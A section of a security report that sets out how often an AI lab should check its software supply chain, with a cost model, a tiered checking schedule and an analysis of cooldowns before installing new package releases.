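Every check takes machine time, staff time or both, so a company has to decide how often each one is worth running. NIST advises matching the frequency to the risk but leaves that calculation to the reader. Some other standards are more detailed, and a few give intervals in days.

### How existing standards set a frequency

NIST's *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations*, a guide from 2011, lists ten things to consider when setting a frequency:

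- how often the safeguard changes, which NIST calls its volatility;
- how much harm a failure of the system could do;
- whether the safeguard or machine has a critical function, as a firewall does;
- weaknesses that earlier assessments found;
- how much risk the organisation will tolerate;
- current threats;
- newly reported vulnerabilities;
- the results of risk assessments;
- the results of reviews of the monitoring strategy;
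- reporting deadlines.

NIST gives examples for these criteria but doesn't set numbers. If a manufacturer issues patches every month, for example, an organisation might scan that product at least monthly. Volatility is probably the most useful criterion for a toolchain, because its parts change at different speeds. A lockfile may change several times a week and a GPU driver twice a year. NIST adds that a safeguard shared by many systems may need more frequent checks than one protecting a single system, and this applies to build pipelines.

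NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* is a catalogue of security controls with blanks for the organisation to fill in. Two of the blanks in *CA-7 Continuous Monitoring* are how often to monitor and how often to assess whether safeguards work. Under *RA-5 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning*, the system's security category guides how often and how thoroughly to scan it.

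The control on tampering gives organisations more choice about when to inspect. *SR-10 Inspection of Systems or Components* allows inspection at random, at a set frequency, or when something indicates a need, such as a change in packaging or factory location. For software, the equivalent would be a new maintainer, a moved repository or an edited release workflow. NIST's supply chain guidance, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SR-10 Inspection Of Systems Or Components*, recommends inspecting products before use and periodically afterwards.

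The payment card industry has a more formal method. Companies that handle card payments follow a standard called PCI DSS, which lets them set the frequency for nine of its requirements by writing a "targeted risk analysis". According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS v4.x* (2023), the company names what it is protecting, the threat, and the factors that make the threat more likely or more harmful, such as exposure to untrusted networks or high staff turnover. It then justifies a frequency, and must review the analysis at least once a year and after any change that could affect the risk. TrustedSec's *Must I TRA?* notes that the analysis was only good practice until March 31, 2025, when it became a requirement.

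The Council also suggests a frequency for each of the nine, including daily malware scans, weekly log reviews, weekly checks for tampering with payment pages, and a review every six months of what software accounts can access. A company that adopts the suggested frequency still has to write the analysis, and it can't use the analysis to check less often than a fixed rule elsewhere in the standard allows. The outside assessor confirms that the company has justified its choice, which is easier than judging whether the choice is right.

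FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, sets the most detailed checking intervals. Its 2026 rules sort services into four classes, A to D, with D the most demanding. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), B and C were formerly "Low" and "Moderate", and A is a new class for providers that plan to achieve a higher one later.

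The interval also depends on whether something is likely to "drift", which FedRAMP (2026) defines as changing in ways that depart from its intended and assessed state. In a toolchain, a researcher's laptop drifts constantly, while a read-only container image hardly does. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) recommends looking for vulnerabilities at least this often:

| What the provider checks | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
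|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samples of similar machines or software | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |
| Everything likely to drift | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Everything else | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |

FedRAMP also recommends automatic checks on samples of anything new or significantly changed. It defines "vulnerability" broadly to include weak credentials and wrong settings, and the methods include supply chain monitoring as well as scanning.

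FedRAMP does not base every interval on risk. A separate rule sets how often providers must confirm that their machines and software are working as documented. A class D service certified under the older system, Rev5, must do this monthly. A class B service under the newer system, 20x, must do it every seven days, even though its class is lower. This is probably because frequent checks take less work under 20x, which relies on automated measurements, than under Rev5, which relies mainly on written plans.

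Providers have to adopt the detection rules from December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March 7, 2027. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027 but brought the date forward after a CISA directive on prioritising security updates. It told providers that its timeframes are maximums and that the monthly scanning most Rev5 services relied on was "insufficient".

| Method | Main factors | Numbers |
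|---|---|---|
| NIST's monitoring guide | Ten criteria, including volatility, harm and threats | Illustrations only |
| NIST's control catalogue | The system's security category; signs of tampering | Blanks for the organisation to fill in |
| PCI DSS targeted risk analysis | The asset, the threat, and what makes it likelier or worse | Suggestions, from daily to yearly |
| FedRAMP | Certification class; likelihood of drift | From 1 day to 6 months |

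None of these methods includes a formula for getting from the factors to the number. A simple model can supply one.

### A model of the cheapest interval

Suppose compromises of a component arrive at an average rate λ, and each day a compromise goes undetected costs the company d. One check costs c and finds an existing compromise with probability p. The company checks every T days and wants to choose the T with the lowest total cost.

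A compromise can begin at any moment between two checks, so the next check comes T/2 days later on average. If that check misses it, the company has to wait another T days for the next one. The average number of misses before a success is 1/p − 1. The mean dwell time, from compromise to discovery, is therefore:

```text
T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)
```

The average cost per day has two parts, the checks and the damage:

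```text
cost = c/T + λdT(1/p − 1/2)
```

Checking more often raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives the cheapest interval, T*:

```text
T* = √( c / (λd(1/p − 1/2)) )
```

Take two invented components. One is a model gateway that holds keys to a dozen paid services. The other is a plotting library that a few researchers use to draw charts. In both cases a check costs $200, or about two hours of an engineer's time, and catches 80% of compromises, so 1/p − 1/2 is 0.75. For the gateway, with one compromise expected every ten years and damage of $50,000 a day:

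```text
λ  = 0.1 / 365 = 0.000274 a day
T* = √( 200 / (0.000274 × 50,000 × 0.75) ) = √19.5 ≈ 4.4 days
```

| | Model gateway | Plotting library |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises a year (λ) | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Damage per day undetected (d) | $50,000 | $500 |
| Cheapest interval (T*) | 4.4 days | 99 days |
| Yearly cost of checks | About $16,500 | About $740 |
| Expected yearly damage | About $16,500 | About $740 |

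The gateway's risk, λ times d, is 500 times the library's, but the company should check it only about 22 times as often, which is roughly the square root of 500. "Commensurate with risk" should therefore not mean "in proportion to risk". If the company checked the gateway every 4.4 days and scaled the library's interval in proportion, it would check the library once every six years.

FedRAMP's checking intervals also vary less than risk does. For things likely to drift, class D providers should check about 13 times as often as class A providers. Under this model, that ratio would suit a risk about 170 times as high.

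The company can round the interval to a convenient number, because checking the gateway weekly instead of every 4.4 days would raise the total cost by only 11%. Checking it monthly would make the total about three and a half times what it is at 4.4 days.

Automation has a larger effect. If a script can do the same check for $2, the gateway's cheapest interval falls to about 11 hours, and the total yearly cost falls from $33,000 to $3,300. But c must include the cost of the time staff spend on false alarms. If one run in ten raises a false alarm that takes $50 of an engineer's time to dismiss, the $2 check costs $7 on average, and the cheapest interval is nearly twice as long.

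Most of NIST's criteria fit into the formula. Volatility and current threats affect λ, while the system's importance affects d. Risk tolerance doesn't fit, because the formula minimises the average cost. A company that couldn't survive a single theft of its weights should check more often than T*.

### Losses that happen at once

The model assumes damage builds up steadily. This is roughly right for a cryptocurrency miner or an intruder who slowly copies training data. But most of the malware in the recent attacks stole credentials within seconds of running, so the loss from that theft is nearly the same whether the next check comes in an hour or a month.

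Suppose each compromise of the gateway also causes an immediate loss of $1 million. At 0.1 compromises a year, this adds $100,000 to the expected yearly cost. Changing the checking interval T does not change this amount, so the cheapest interval is still 4.4 days.

Checking each release before installing it can reduce the expected losses. If the company updates the gateway 50 times a year and spends $200 on each check, it pays $10,000 a year. If the checks catch half of the malicious releases, they save $50,000 a year in immediate losses alone. The 50% is a guess, but the checks would cover their cost even if they caught only 10%.

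Frequent scanning is a poor defense against malicious releases that are available only briefly. The malicious LiteLLM release in October was on PyPI for 103 minutes. A check at one random moment each day has a 103 in 1,440 chance, or about 7%, of falling within a window that long. The chance is 1% for a weekly check and 43% for a check every four hours. An hourly check is certain to fall within the window, but it may come after the release has been installed.

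### When to use an event and when to use a clock

An event-triggered check suits a change that the company can observe and that could do immediate harm, such as a software install or an edited workflow. Periodic checks suit changes that happen without a clear signal, such as a colleague gradually acquiring more permissions than they need, or a researcher installing a package by hand on a machine that bypasses the company's download server.

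Most components need both periodic and triggered checks, because triggers can fail. Someone may forget to connect a new repository to the system that watches for changes, or an advisory may never reach the right person. An attacker may also disable the trigger, just as the LiteLLM attacker disabled the restrictions on the release repository. The periodic check should therefore run on a separate system, under an account that the build pipeline can't control.

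With reliable triggers, the company can run periodic checks less often. If event-triggered checks stop 95% of the gateway's compromises before they start, only one twentieth of the original λ is left for the periodic check, and its cheapest interval grows by a factor of √20, from 4.4 days to about 20. The company should measure the 95% instead of assuming it, for example by making harmless test changes and counting how many trigger a check.

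The cost of event-triggered checks depends on the number of events. The software company in SAP's test of malware detectors had about 43 package releases a day to consider. Checking them all would cost about $31,000 a year at $2 each, or more than $3 million at $200 each. Checks on ordinary package updates therefore have to be automatic, with a person examining only suspicious updates and the few components that hold important keys.

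### Nobody knows λ

The model's weakest input is the rate of compromise. Known attacks are a poor guide to it because they leave out any that went unnoticed. A company's own history doesn't help much either. In SAP's test, no known attack hit any of the company's 584 packages in 37 days, which is equivalent to watching one package for about 59 years. The true rate could still be as high as 5% per package per year (at 95% confidence), or a thousand times lower than that.

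Errors in estimating λ matter less because the interval depends on its square root. If the true λ is four times the company's estimate, its interval is twice as long as it should be and its total cost is 25% above the minimum. A tenfold error raises the cost to 74% above the minimum, and a hundredfold error makes it five times the minimum. The company therefore needs only a rough idea of λ, and sorting components into three or four tiers is probably as precise as the evidence allows.

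The estimate of d is uncertain too, but a company can improve it, because it knows which keys a component can read and can examine what each key would let a thief do. Access is therefore a better basis for a tier than a guess about how attractive the component is to attackers.

### A scanner that misses the same thing every night

The formula assumes that each check has an independent 80% chance of success. That may be fair for a tired reviewer, but a scanner with no rule for a particular piece of malware will miss it every time until someone updates the rules.

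Suppose that a scanner recognises 80% of compromises the first time and never recognises the other 20%, which last 180 days until someone outside the company finds them. With weekly scans, the mean dwell time is:

```text
0.8 × 3.5 days + 0.2 × 180 days = 38.8 days
```

The original formula would have given 5.25 days. Scanning daily instead of weekly reduces the 38.8 days only to 36.4. Keeping the weekly scan and adding a second, unrelated weekly check that catches half of what the scanner misses would reduce the 38.8 days to about 21. Once a company scans weekly, it will often gain more from adding a different kind of check than from scanning more often.

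Repeating a scan becomes useful again when the scanner has changed, so a company should rescan its important components after a major update to the scanner's rules and record which version of the rules produced each result. It should also investigate any scan that fails to run. FedRAMP requires providers to treat a failure in their detection process as a vulnerability.

### Attackers who adapt

The model treats compromises like equipment failures, which happen at a rate that doesn't depend on the inspection schedule. But an attacker can choose when to strike, test malware against popular scanners first, or pick a different target if a company is too well defended. According to Wang, the malicious LiteLLM release in October came out at about 4:40 a.m. in California, which slowed the response. The timing may have been a coincidence, but an attacker could easily choose such an hour.

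*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this problem as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a secret key. Either player can take control at any time by making a move, which has a fixed cost. Neither can see who is in control until they move, so a player may move when they already have control. Each player's score is the share of time they were in control, minus the cost of their moves.

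In FlipIt, a defender's move always removes the attacker, so it is more like replacing a key or rebuilding a machine from a clean image than running a scan, which may miss the attacker. The game is useful for deciding how often to take such steps when there is no sign of a break-in.

In the simplest version, both players move at fixed intervals, each starting at a random time. Suppose that control of a build server is worth $2,000 a day to either side. Each break-in costs the attacker $20,000, and each rebuild with new keys costs the defender $5,000. If the defender rebuilds every T days, and the attacker strikes no more often than that, a successful attacker keeps control for T/2 days on average. The attacker breaks even when:

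```text
$2,000 × T/2 = $20,000, so T = 20 days
```

If the defender rebuilds more often than every 20 days, the attacker loses money on average and does best by giving up. The defender should therefore consider the attacker's costs as well as its own. Anything that makes a break-in more expensive, such as requiring a second person to approve releases, lets the defender rebuild less often.

The game also has an equilibrium, a pair of schedules that neither player can improve on alone. Here the defender rebuilds every 20 days, and the attacker breaks in every 80 days and holds the server an eighth of the time. The defender does better by committing to a slightly faster schedule that deters the attacker, as long as the attacker knows about it and believes it. If the defender then rebuilds less often because nothing has happened for a year, the attack becomes profitable again.

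Fixed intervals work well only if the attacker can't learn the timing. Van Dijk and colleagues showed that, for a given number of moves, even spacing is the defender's best choice against an attacker who gets no information during the game. But an intruder who can read a build server's task list knows when the next rebuild is due. They can strike just after each rebuild and keep control for the full T days instead of half of them. In the example, the defender would then have to rebuild every 10 days to make the attack unprofitable.

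Random timing removes this advantage but makes detection slower on average. With a perfect check every seventh day, a compromise goes undetected for 3.5 days on average. If the gaps between checks are completely random and average seven days, the average rises to seven days. Checking once at a random time in each week is a reasonable middle option, with an average of about 4.1 days. This modest delay is a good reason to use the "at random" option in NIST's control on tampering, at least for checks that an intruder might predict.

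Like the simple model, FlipIt is weak when the attacker gets most of the value at once. Someone who copies a lab's unreleased weights in an hour still has them after the lab rebuilds the server the following week.

### A schedule for an invented lab

A hypothetical lab of 60 people fine-tunes open-weight models, serves them to customers, and is training one large model of its own. It sorts components into tiers by what they can reach. For each tier, it picks rough values of λ and d, then calculates T* for an automated check that costs $2 and a manual check that costs $200, with p at 0.8 for both.

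| Tier | What the component can reach | Assumed λ and d | T*, automated | T*, by hand | Intervals the lab uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publishing rights, production keys or unreleased weights | 0.1 a year, $50,000 a day | 11 hours | 4.4 days | Twice a day; weekly |
| 2 | Training or serving machines, but none of the above | 0.05 a year, $5,000 a day | 2 days | 20 days | Daily; monthly |
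| 3 | Only an isolated environment without credentials | 0.02 a year, $500 a day | 10 days | 99 days | Weekly; quarterly |

The full schedule below starts with the checks triggered by events because they are the main defence against theft at installation. The periodic checks are meant to catch what those miss. The lab also makes most new releases wait before anyone can install them.

| Component | Tier | Triggering events | Periodic backstop | Evidence kept | What moves it to another tier |
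|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages in the release pipeline | 1 | Any change to the lockfile; new advisory; new maintainer | Twice a day: CVE lookup and comparison with the lockfile. Weekly: review of exceptions | Lockfile history, download log, scan results | Down to 2 if the job that uses them loses its credentials |
| Packages for fine-tuning public models | 2 | Same as above | Daily: same automated checks. Monthly: inspection of a few machines | Same as above | Up to 1 if the job can read the lab's own model |
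| Container base images | 2 | New digest; supplier's advisory | Daily: CVE lookup. Monthly: review of old images still running | Digest, SBOM, signature result | Up to 1 if the gateway or release pipeline uses the image |
| Pipeline steps and release rules | 1 | Any edit; any change to who can approve a release | Twice a day: comparison with the approved copy. Weekly: attempt to release without approval | Approved copy, differences, reviewer's name | Down to 2 for jobs without secrets |
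| Tokens and keys | 1 | Suspected leak; break-in at a supplier; departure of a staff member | Twice a day: search for exposed keys. Weekly: test that revoked keys fail | List of keys with owner, powers and expiry date; test results | Down to 2 if the key can only read public data |
| Security scanners | 1 | New version; new rules; sudden change in results | Twice a day: scan of a package with a known flaw. Weekly: review of the scanner's access | Versions of program and rules, test results | Down to 2 if it scans copies of files on a machine with no secrets |
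| GPU drivers and firmware | 2 | Update; supplier's advisory; hardware repair | Daily: version comparison. Monthly: inspection of a few machines | Version on each machine, file hashes | Up to 1 on machines that train the lab's own model |
| Compilers | 2 | New version; unexplained difference between builds | Daily: hash comparison. Monthly: one build repeated on a separate machine | Hashes of both builds | Up to 1 if they build software that customers install |
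| Downloaded models and their scripts | 2 | Download; change to any file; request to run the model's own code | Daily: hash comparison. Monthly: rescan with updated tools | Hash of every file, uploader's account, sandbox log | Down to 3 if used only in an isolated test |
| The lab's own weights | 1 | Copy, export or change in the model registry | Twice a day: comparison with signed hashes. Weekly: review of who has access | Signed hashes, access log | Down to 2 after publication, when theft no longer matters but tampering does |
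| Serving engine and gateway | 1 | New release; changed settings; newly opened port | Twice a day: scan from outside for open ports. Weekly: review of stored keys | Image digest, settings, port scans | Down to 2 if it holds no keys and accepts only internal connections |
| Coding agents and plug-ins | 1 | New model, plug-in, instruction or permission | Twice a day: comparison of settings. Weekly: attempt to get out of the container | Settings, plug-in versions, command log | Down to 2 if it has no access to credentials |
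| Notebook extensions for charts | 3 | Installation; update | Weekly: CVE lookup. Quarterly: removal of unused extensions | List of installed versions | Up to 2 if installed on a training machine |

The lab raises a component by one tier for six months, regardless of what it can reach, if attackers have compromised its maker within the past year or if the maker hasn't explained how an attack happened. LiteLLM, which had malicious releases in March and October, would qualify, but as a gateway it is already in tier 1. For components already in that tier, the lab halves the time between checks instead.

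The lab reviews the whole schedule once a year and after any change that could affect its risk, as PCI DSS requires for its risk analyses. It records its estimates of λ, d, c and p for each tier so that an auditor can question the numbers as well as the conclusions. It treats a skipped check as a finding that someone must explain.

The schedule has seven components in tier 1, five in tier 2 and one in tier 3. At two hours each, the periodic manual checks would take about 860 hours a year, or roughly half one engineer's time. A lab that can't spare this could check less often, but it would usually do better to reduce what the components can reach. For example, moving the scanner to a machine with no secrets would cut its manual checks from 52 a year to 12.

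## Should a new release be installed at once or after a wait?

The lab in the previous section makes most new releases wait before anyone can install them. The wait helps against malicious releases, because people usually find them within hours or days. But when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, the wait keeps the lab on the flawed version for longer. The lab can't tell from the version number which kind of release it has, and the maintainers may not yet know that someone has tampered with a release.

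### The case for waiting

Developers call such a wait a cooldown, a name that Willison (2025) credits to William Woodruff. In November 2025, Woodruff compared ten attacks on open-source software and estimated how long each lasted, from the publication of malicious code until the attacker was stopped. By his estimates, eight of the ten lasted less than a week, and a 14-day wait would have stopped all but one (quoted in *on dependency cooldowns*, a critical reply by insanitybit, 2025).

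The argument for waiting is that someone usually finds a malicious release quickly once it is public, even though the attacker may have spent weeks or months inside the project before publishing it. In the October attack on LiteLLM, preparation took 11 days, and the malicious release was on PyPI for less than two hours.

GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026, and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. In one incident, an attacker tricked a maintainer into revealing a password and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and about a dozen other JavaScript packages, which together have more than two billion weekly downloads. The malicious versions were available for about two hours.

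Both lists include only famous attacks, so "eight out of ten" is not a rate for all attacks. Still, the evidence from AI packages also favors waiting. A seven-day wait would have avoided every malicious release in the earlier table whose exposure window is known. Three days would have been too short for torchtriton, which stayed on PyPI for about five days.

### How the tools wait

An installer with a cooldown ignores every version that is too new and picks the latest of the rest. In uv, a fast alternative to pip, a project needs two lines in its settings file:

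```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "1 week"
```

Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) gives an invented example. A project accepts any version of LiteLLM from 1.80 up to 2. Version 1.80.8, published yesterday, is malicious, and 1.80.6 is three weeks old and safe. An update would install 1.80.8 without the setting, but installs 1.80.6 with it.

*Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes how most of the main tools added this feature within a year. Dependabot, also in the table, is the GitHub service that proposes dependency updates to a project.

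| Tool | Setting | Available since | Exceptions and defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| pip | `uploaded-prior-to` | January 2026 for fixed dates, April 2026 for periods such as seven days | The user sets the period |
| uv | `exclude-newer` | December 2025 for periods | Each package can have its own period |
| npm | `min-release-age` | February 2026 | Later versions accept a list of exempt packages |
| pnpm | `minimumReleaseAge` | September 2025 | Accepts a list of exempt packages; covers indirect dependencies |
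| Dependabot | `cooldown` | July 2025 | Now three days by default; security updates skip it |

A fixed cutoff date in pip gives the same result whenever someone runs the installation. That is useful for repeating an experiment, but a security cooldown needs a cutoff that moves forward each day. According to Willison, pip has supported this since version 26.1.

Dependabot's default cooldown covers only the updates that Dependabot proposes. A developer or coding agent can still install a package that is ten minutes old, so the company should also set a cooldown in the installer. Teams that use conda, another package manager common in scientific Python, need a compatible program, Mamba, which added cooldowns in August 2026. The VS Code editor delays automatic extension updates by only two hours, and it exempts extensions from Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI.

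Some components have no reliable publication date. For reusable pipeline steps, Dependabot uses the date of the underlying commit, so a step written 100 days ago and released yesterday passes a seven-day cooldown. The moved tags in the Trivy attack pointed to commits with the original dates, so a cooldown probably wouldn't have protected pipelines that used them. In *Dependency cooldowns*, Schneider distinguishes this from the attacks on packages.

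### If everyone waits, who notices?

Cooldowns may work only because other people don't use them. Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that those who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. If everyone waited seven days, a malicious release might go unnoticed for seven days longer.

The record only partly supports the usual reply that security companies scan new packages as soon as they appear and don't need victims to alert them. Security companies found the malicious releases of PyTorch Lightning and, in October, LiteLLM. But users found the one at Ultralytics, and engineers found the March attack on LiteLLM because it crashed a machine. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* also notes that detection tools work only if someone has written rules for the signs an attacker leaves.

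If everyone waited, some attacks would therefore probably last longer. That is also a long way off, since many people install software by hand or ignore the setting. A large company could reduce its own free-riding by installing new releases early on an isolated machine with fake credentials and reporting what it finds.

Attackers could also adapt by publishing code that does nothing for eight days and then steals credentials. insanitybit points out that nobody knows how attacks would have changed if cooldowns had been normal, so we can't conclude from past windows that waiting will keep working. But such a delay would give scanners and curious developers eight days to read the code before it steals anything.

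Even a 30-day cooldown would have ended before anyone discovered the xz backdoor, the work of a patient attacker. Heffner's *patch fast let it bake* explains that the attacker hid it in disguised test files inside the release archives. The backdoor was designed to let someone into a machine through its remote login service without a password. A much longer delay did protect most users, because Linux distributions such as Debian move new software through test editions before it reaches the stable one. Few AI teams could wait that long for a serving engine or a training framework, because the software changes too fast.

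GitHub accepts that a cooldown does little against dormant backdoors or compromised build systems. The claim about build systems seems too broad, since a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the October attack on LiteLLM's build pipeline.

Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting doesn't make a package trustworthy. It recommends a repository firewall, which Sonatype sells, to block suspicious releases before developers can download them. insanitybit would prefer package managers to stop installation code from reading credentials or using the network. Both measures can be combined with a cooldown, which takes much less work to set up.

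### Letting security fixes through

The most practical objection to a cooldown is that it delays security fixes. The delay is often shorter than expected because, as with the npm flaws described earlier, the fix tends to come out before the flaw becomes public. *PoCEvolve* (2026) examined 31,935 CVE records that link to a fix on GitHub. In 97.1% of them, developers had added the fix to the code before the CVE appeared, with a median gap of 18 days. If a release containing the fix comes out two weeks before the announcement, a seven-day cooldown will have ended by then.

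Attackers can use the gap between a fix's release and its announcement to read the corrected code and work out the flaw. *PoCEvolve* is about using AI to turn such fixes into working attacks. If the fix and the announcement come out on the same day, the cooldown leaves users exposed to a publicly known flaw for the full seven days.

Dependabot avoids this by exempting security updates from its cooldown. If an advisory lists a flaw in the version a project uses, Dependabot proposes the fixed version immediately. For that update, it also switches off the project's own cooldown in pnpm and Yarn, another JavaScript package manager.

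insanitybit describes how an attacker who controls a package could abuse the exemption by publishing a malicious version, then reporting a flaw in the previous one. Tools would treat the malicious version as an urgent fix and install it without waiting. None of the attacks described in this report worked this way, but the idea is realistic because a maintainer's account can both publish releases and write advisories.

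The false advisory would first have to reach the databases that update tools consult, which can take time. In the LMDeploy case described below, the maintainers' advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page three days after they published it in their own repository. Three days would be enough for researchers to catch many malicious releases. The delay also slows genuine fixes.

A company can make the exemption harder to abuse by allowing only the exact version named in the advisory. Cargo, Rust's package manager, is testing a similar design in which a developer who wants a new version early has to request it by number, and Cargo records the choice in the lockfile. The exempt release should still go through the origin checks and malware scan, which take minutes. Someone should also compare it with the previous release. A security fix often changes only a few files, so a new startup file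 or an unfamiliar web address should stand out.

### How quickly attackers use published flaws

Figures for the time from disclosure to attack differ wildly:

| Source | Flaws counted | Median time from publication to exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Clock | Exploited in 2025 | 0 days |
| VulnCheck | Newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 | 80 days |
| CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre | All with recorded exploitation after disclosure, excluding bulk listings | 298 days |

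The first figure is from *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the second from Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, and the third from Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*. The figures cover different flaws and are based on different ways of dating the attacks. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that about two thirds of their exploitation dates were only the days a catalogue listed the flaw, so the first attack may have come much earlier.

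These three medians don't measure how likely an attack is, because they leave out flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, which are the great majority. The four groups of software makers in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) add up to about 103,000 flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026. Attackers had exploited 1,624 of them (1.6%) by late October 2026.

Attacks soon after publication are even rarer. Garrity counts roughly 200 flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, about the same as in earlier years. That is about 0.6% of the roughly 35,000 flaws published in those six months. For some of the 200, updating after the announcement would have been too late. Of all the flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited, 23% had been attacked on or before the day the CVE came out.

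Waiting is riskier for software that anyone on the internet can reach. On April 21, 2026, an advisory about a flaw in LMDeploy, a serving engine, appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports that an attacker tried to exploit the flaw on one of the company's decoy servers 12 hours and 31 minutes later, although nobody had published a working attack.

The flaw in LMDeploy was that the server would fetch an image from any web address a user sent, without checking where the address led. The attacker sent it internal addresses. In eight minutes, they tried to get the server's cloud credentials, looked for databases on the same machine, and tested whether the server could connect to outside systems. A serving engine often has access to stored models and training data, so stolen cloud credentials could expose those too.

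In March 2026, the same company saw attacks on Langflow, a program for building AI agents, within 20 hours of an advisory about a flaw in it. The flaw let anyone run Python code on an exposed server with a single request and no password, according to Sysdig. Garrity lists 28 flaws in AI systems that were first reported as exploited in the first half of the year. Quick updates would not have protected Ray's dashboard, which has no login by design.

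Sysdig counts its 12 hours from when the advisory appeared on the main advisory page. The maintainers had published it in their own repository three days earlier, so a company that watched the repository had about three and a half days to update. A company that checked for advisories once a week could have learned of it too late from either source.

Official deadlines are also getting shorter. Garrity describes a 2026 CISA directive that calls for some fixes within three days, depending on factors such as whether attackers are already using the flaw and whether the system is publicly exposed. A seven-day cooldown without exceptions would make that deadline impossible to meet.

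### How quickly people update

Most projects are slow to install new releases for reasons unrelated to cooldowns. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tracked flaws in Maven packages and recorded 1,677 cases in which a project eventually installed the fixed version. Maven is for Java, so the figures may not carry over to Python.

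| Dependabot at the time of the update | Median delay after the fixed release | More than 30 days late |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of use | 110.6 days | 71.6% |
| Security updates only | 73.2 days | 63.8% |
| Regular version updates | 10.4 days | 42.3% |

Only 8.5% of the cases were in the last group. Projects that set up regular updates may also be better maintained in other ways, so Dependabot probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The true delays are likely longer, because the table leaves out projects that never updated.

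Developers seldom seemed to be reacting to the security flaw. Only 7% of a sample of related discussions and proposed changes mentioned it. The fix usually arrived in an ordinary update, so a project that updates often gets many security fixes without its developers having to recognise them.

A company that now updates by hand every few months can add a seven-day cooldown and still update faster than before if it also automates its updates. Adding seven days to the 10.4-day median with Dependabot would give 17.4 days, less than a sixth of the median without it.

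Cooldowns are still uncommon. In *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*, Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, 135 of them (9.2%) had set a cooldown, most often of seven days, and none of those had abandoned it entirely. In 43 cases, a project set one because of a warning from a security tool such as zizmor, so a good default or an automatic warning may persuade more teams than an article would.

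Among projects written mainly in Python, the share was 15.4%. Tanaka and colleagues did not count cooldowns set in pip or uv, and they finished before Dependabot's three-day default began, so more projects are waiting now.

Comparable figures for ML projects are scarce. Liu, Hu and colleagues found that three quarters of the language-model projects with a dependency list included a package with a known flaw. This suggests that many of these projects update slowly too, but it doesn't show how many days late their updates were.

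### One decision in numbers

Suppose a company is considering a seven-day cooldown, with no exceptions, for both a serving engine that anyone on the internet can reach and a training library on an isolated cluster. For simplicity, suppose also that a compromise of a given component does the same harm whether it comes from a malicious release or a published flaw.

The company assumes that, if it installed every release immediately, it would get a malicious release of each component twice in 100 years. It uses Woodruff's figure of eight in ten for the share of these that the cooldown would stop. It also assumes that each component has six newly published flaws a year, and that the fix for each comes out the day the flaw is announced.

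For the training library, the estimate uses the average risk calculated above, 0.6% per flaw. For the serving engine, it uses an assumed risk ten times as high, 6%, because attackers reached LMDeploy and Langflow quickly. It also assumes that an attack, once begun, has a one in two chance of reaching the exposed server that week and a one in 100 chance of reaching the isolated library.

| | Serving engine | Training library |
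|---|---|---|
| Malicious releases avoided in 100 years | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |
| Published flaws in 100 years | 600 | 600 |
| Chance that attackers use a given flaw early | 6% | 0.6% |
| Chance that they reach this machine | 50% | 1% |
| Compromises added by waiting | 600 × 0.06 × 0.5 = 18 | 600 × 0.006 × 0.01 = 0.04 |

Waiting is clearly right for the training library, where it prevents about 40 times as many compromises as it causes. For the serving engine, waiting causes about 11 times as many compromises as it prevents. The calculation somewhat overstates the harm from waiting, because the 0.6% covers a whole month and many fixes come out before the announcement.

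The result for the serving engine depends heavily on the assumed tenfold risk. At the average risk of 0.6%, waiting would add 1.8 compromises and avoid 1.6, which is nearly equal. The result also depends on the rate of malicious releases. LiteLLM had two attacks in 2026, and on these numbers a company that expected even one malicious release every four years would do better to wait.

The company can get most of both benefits by waiting on every release except those that fix published flaws. If the serving engine has 50 releases a year and six fix published flaws, the company can install those six at once and delay the other 44. It would still avoid about 1.4 of the 1.6 malicious releases, assuming attackers don't target the exempt ones, and waiting would add almost none of the 18 compromises.

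The company can delay nearly every update to the training library, including most security fixes. But it should check where else the library is installed. Developers often try out a library on a laptop that holds their keys before they use it on the cluster, and a malicious release could steal those keys long before it reached an isolated machine. The cooldown should therefore apply to the laptops too.

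If a company can't install a fix for its serving engine immediately, for instance because the new version breaks its model, it can make the flaw harder to exploit while it tests the update. For LMDeploy, Sysdig suggested removing image URLs from incoming requests or switching off the image feature. It also recommended blocking outgoing connections except to the storage and logging services the engine needs, which would also limit the damage from many similar, unpublished flaws.
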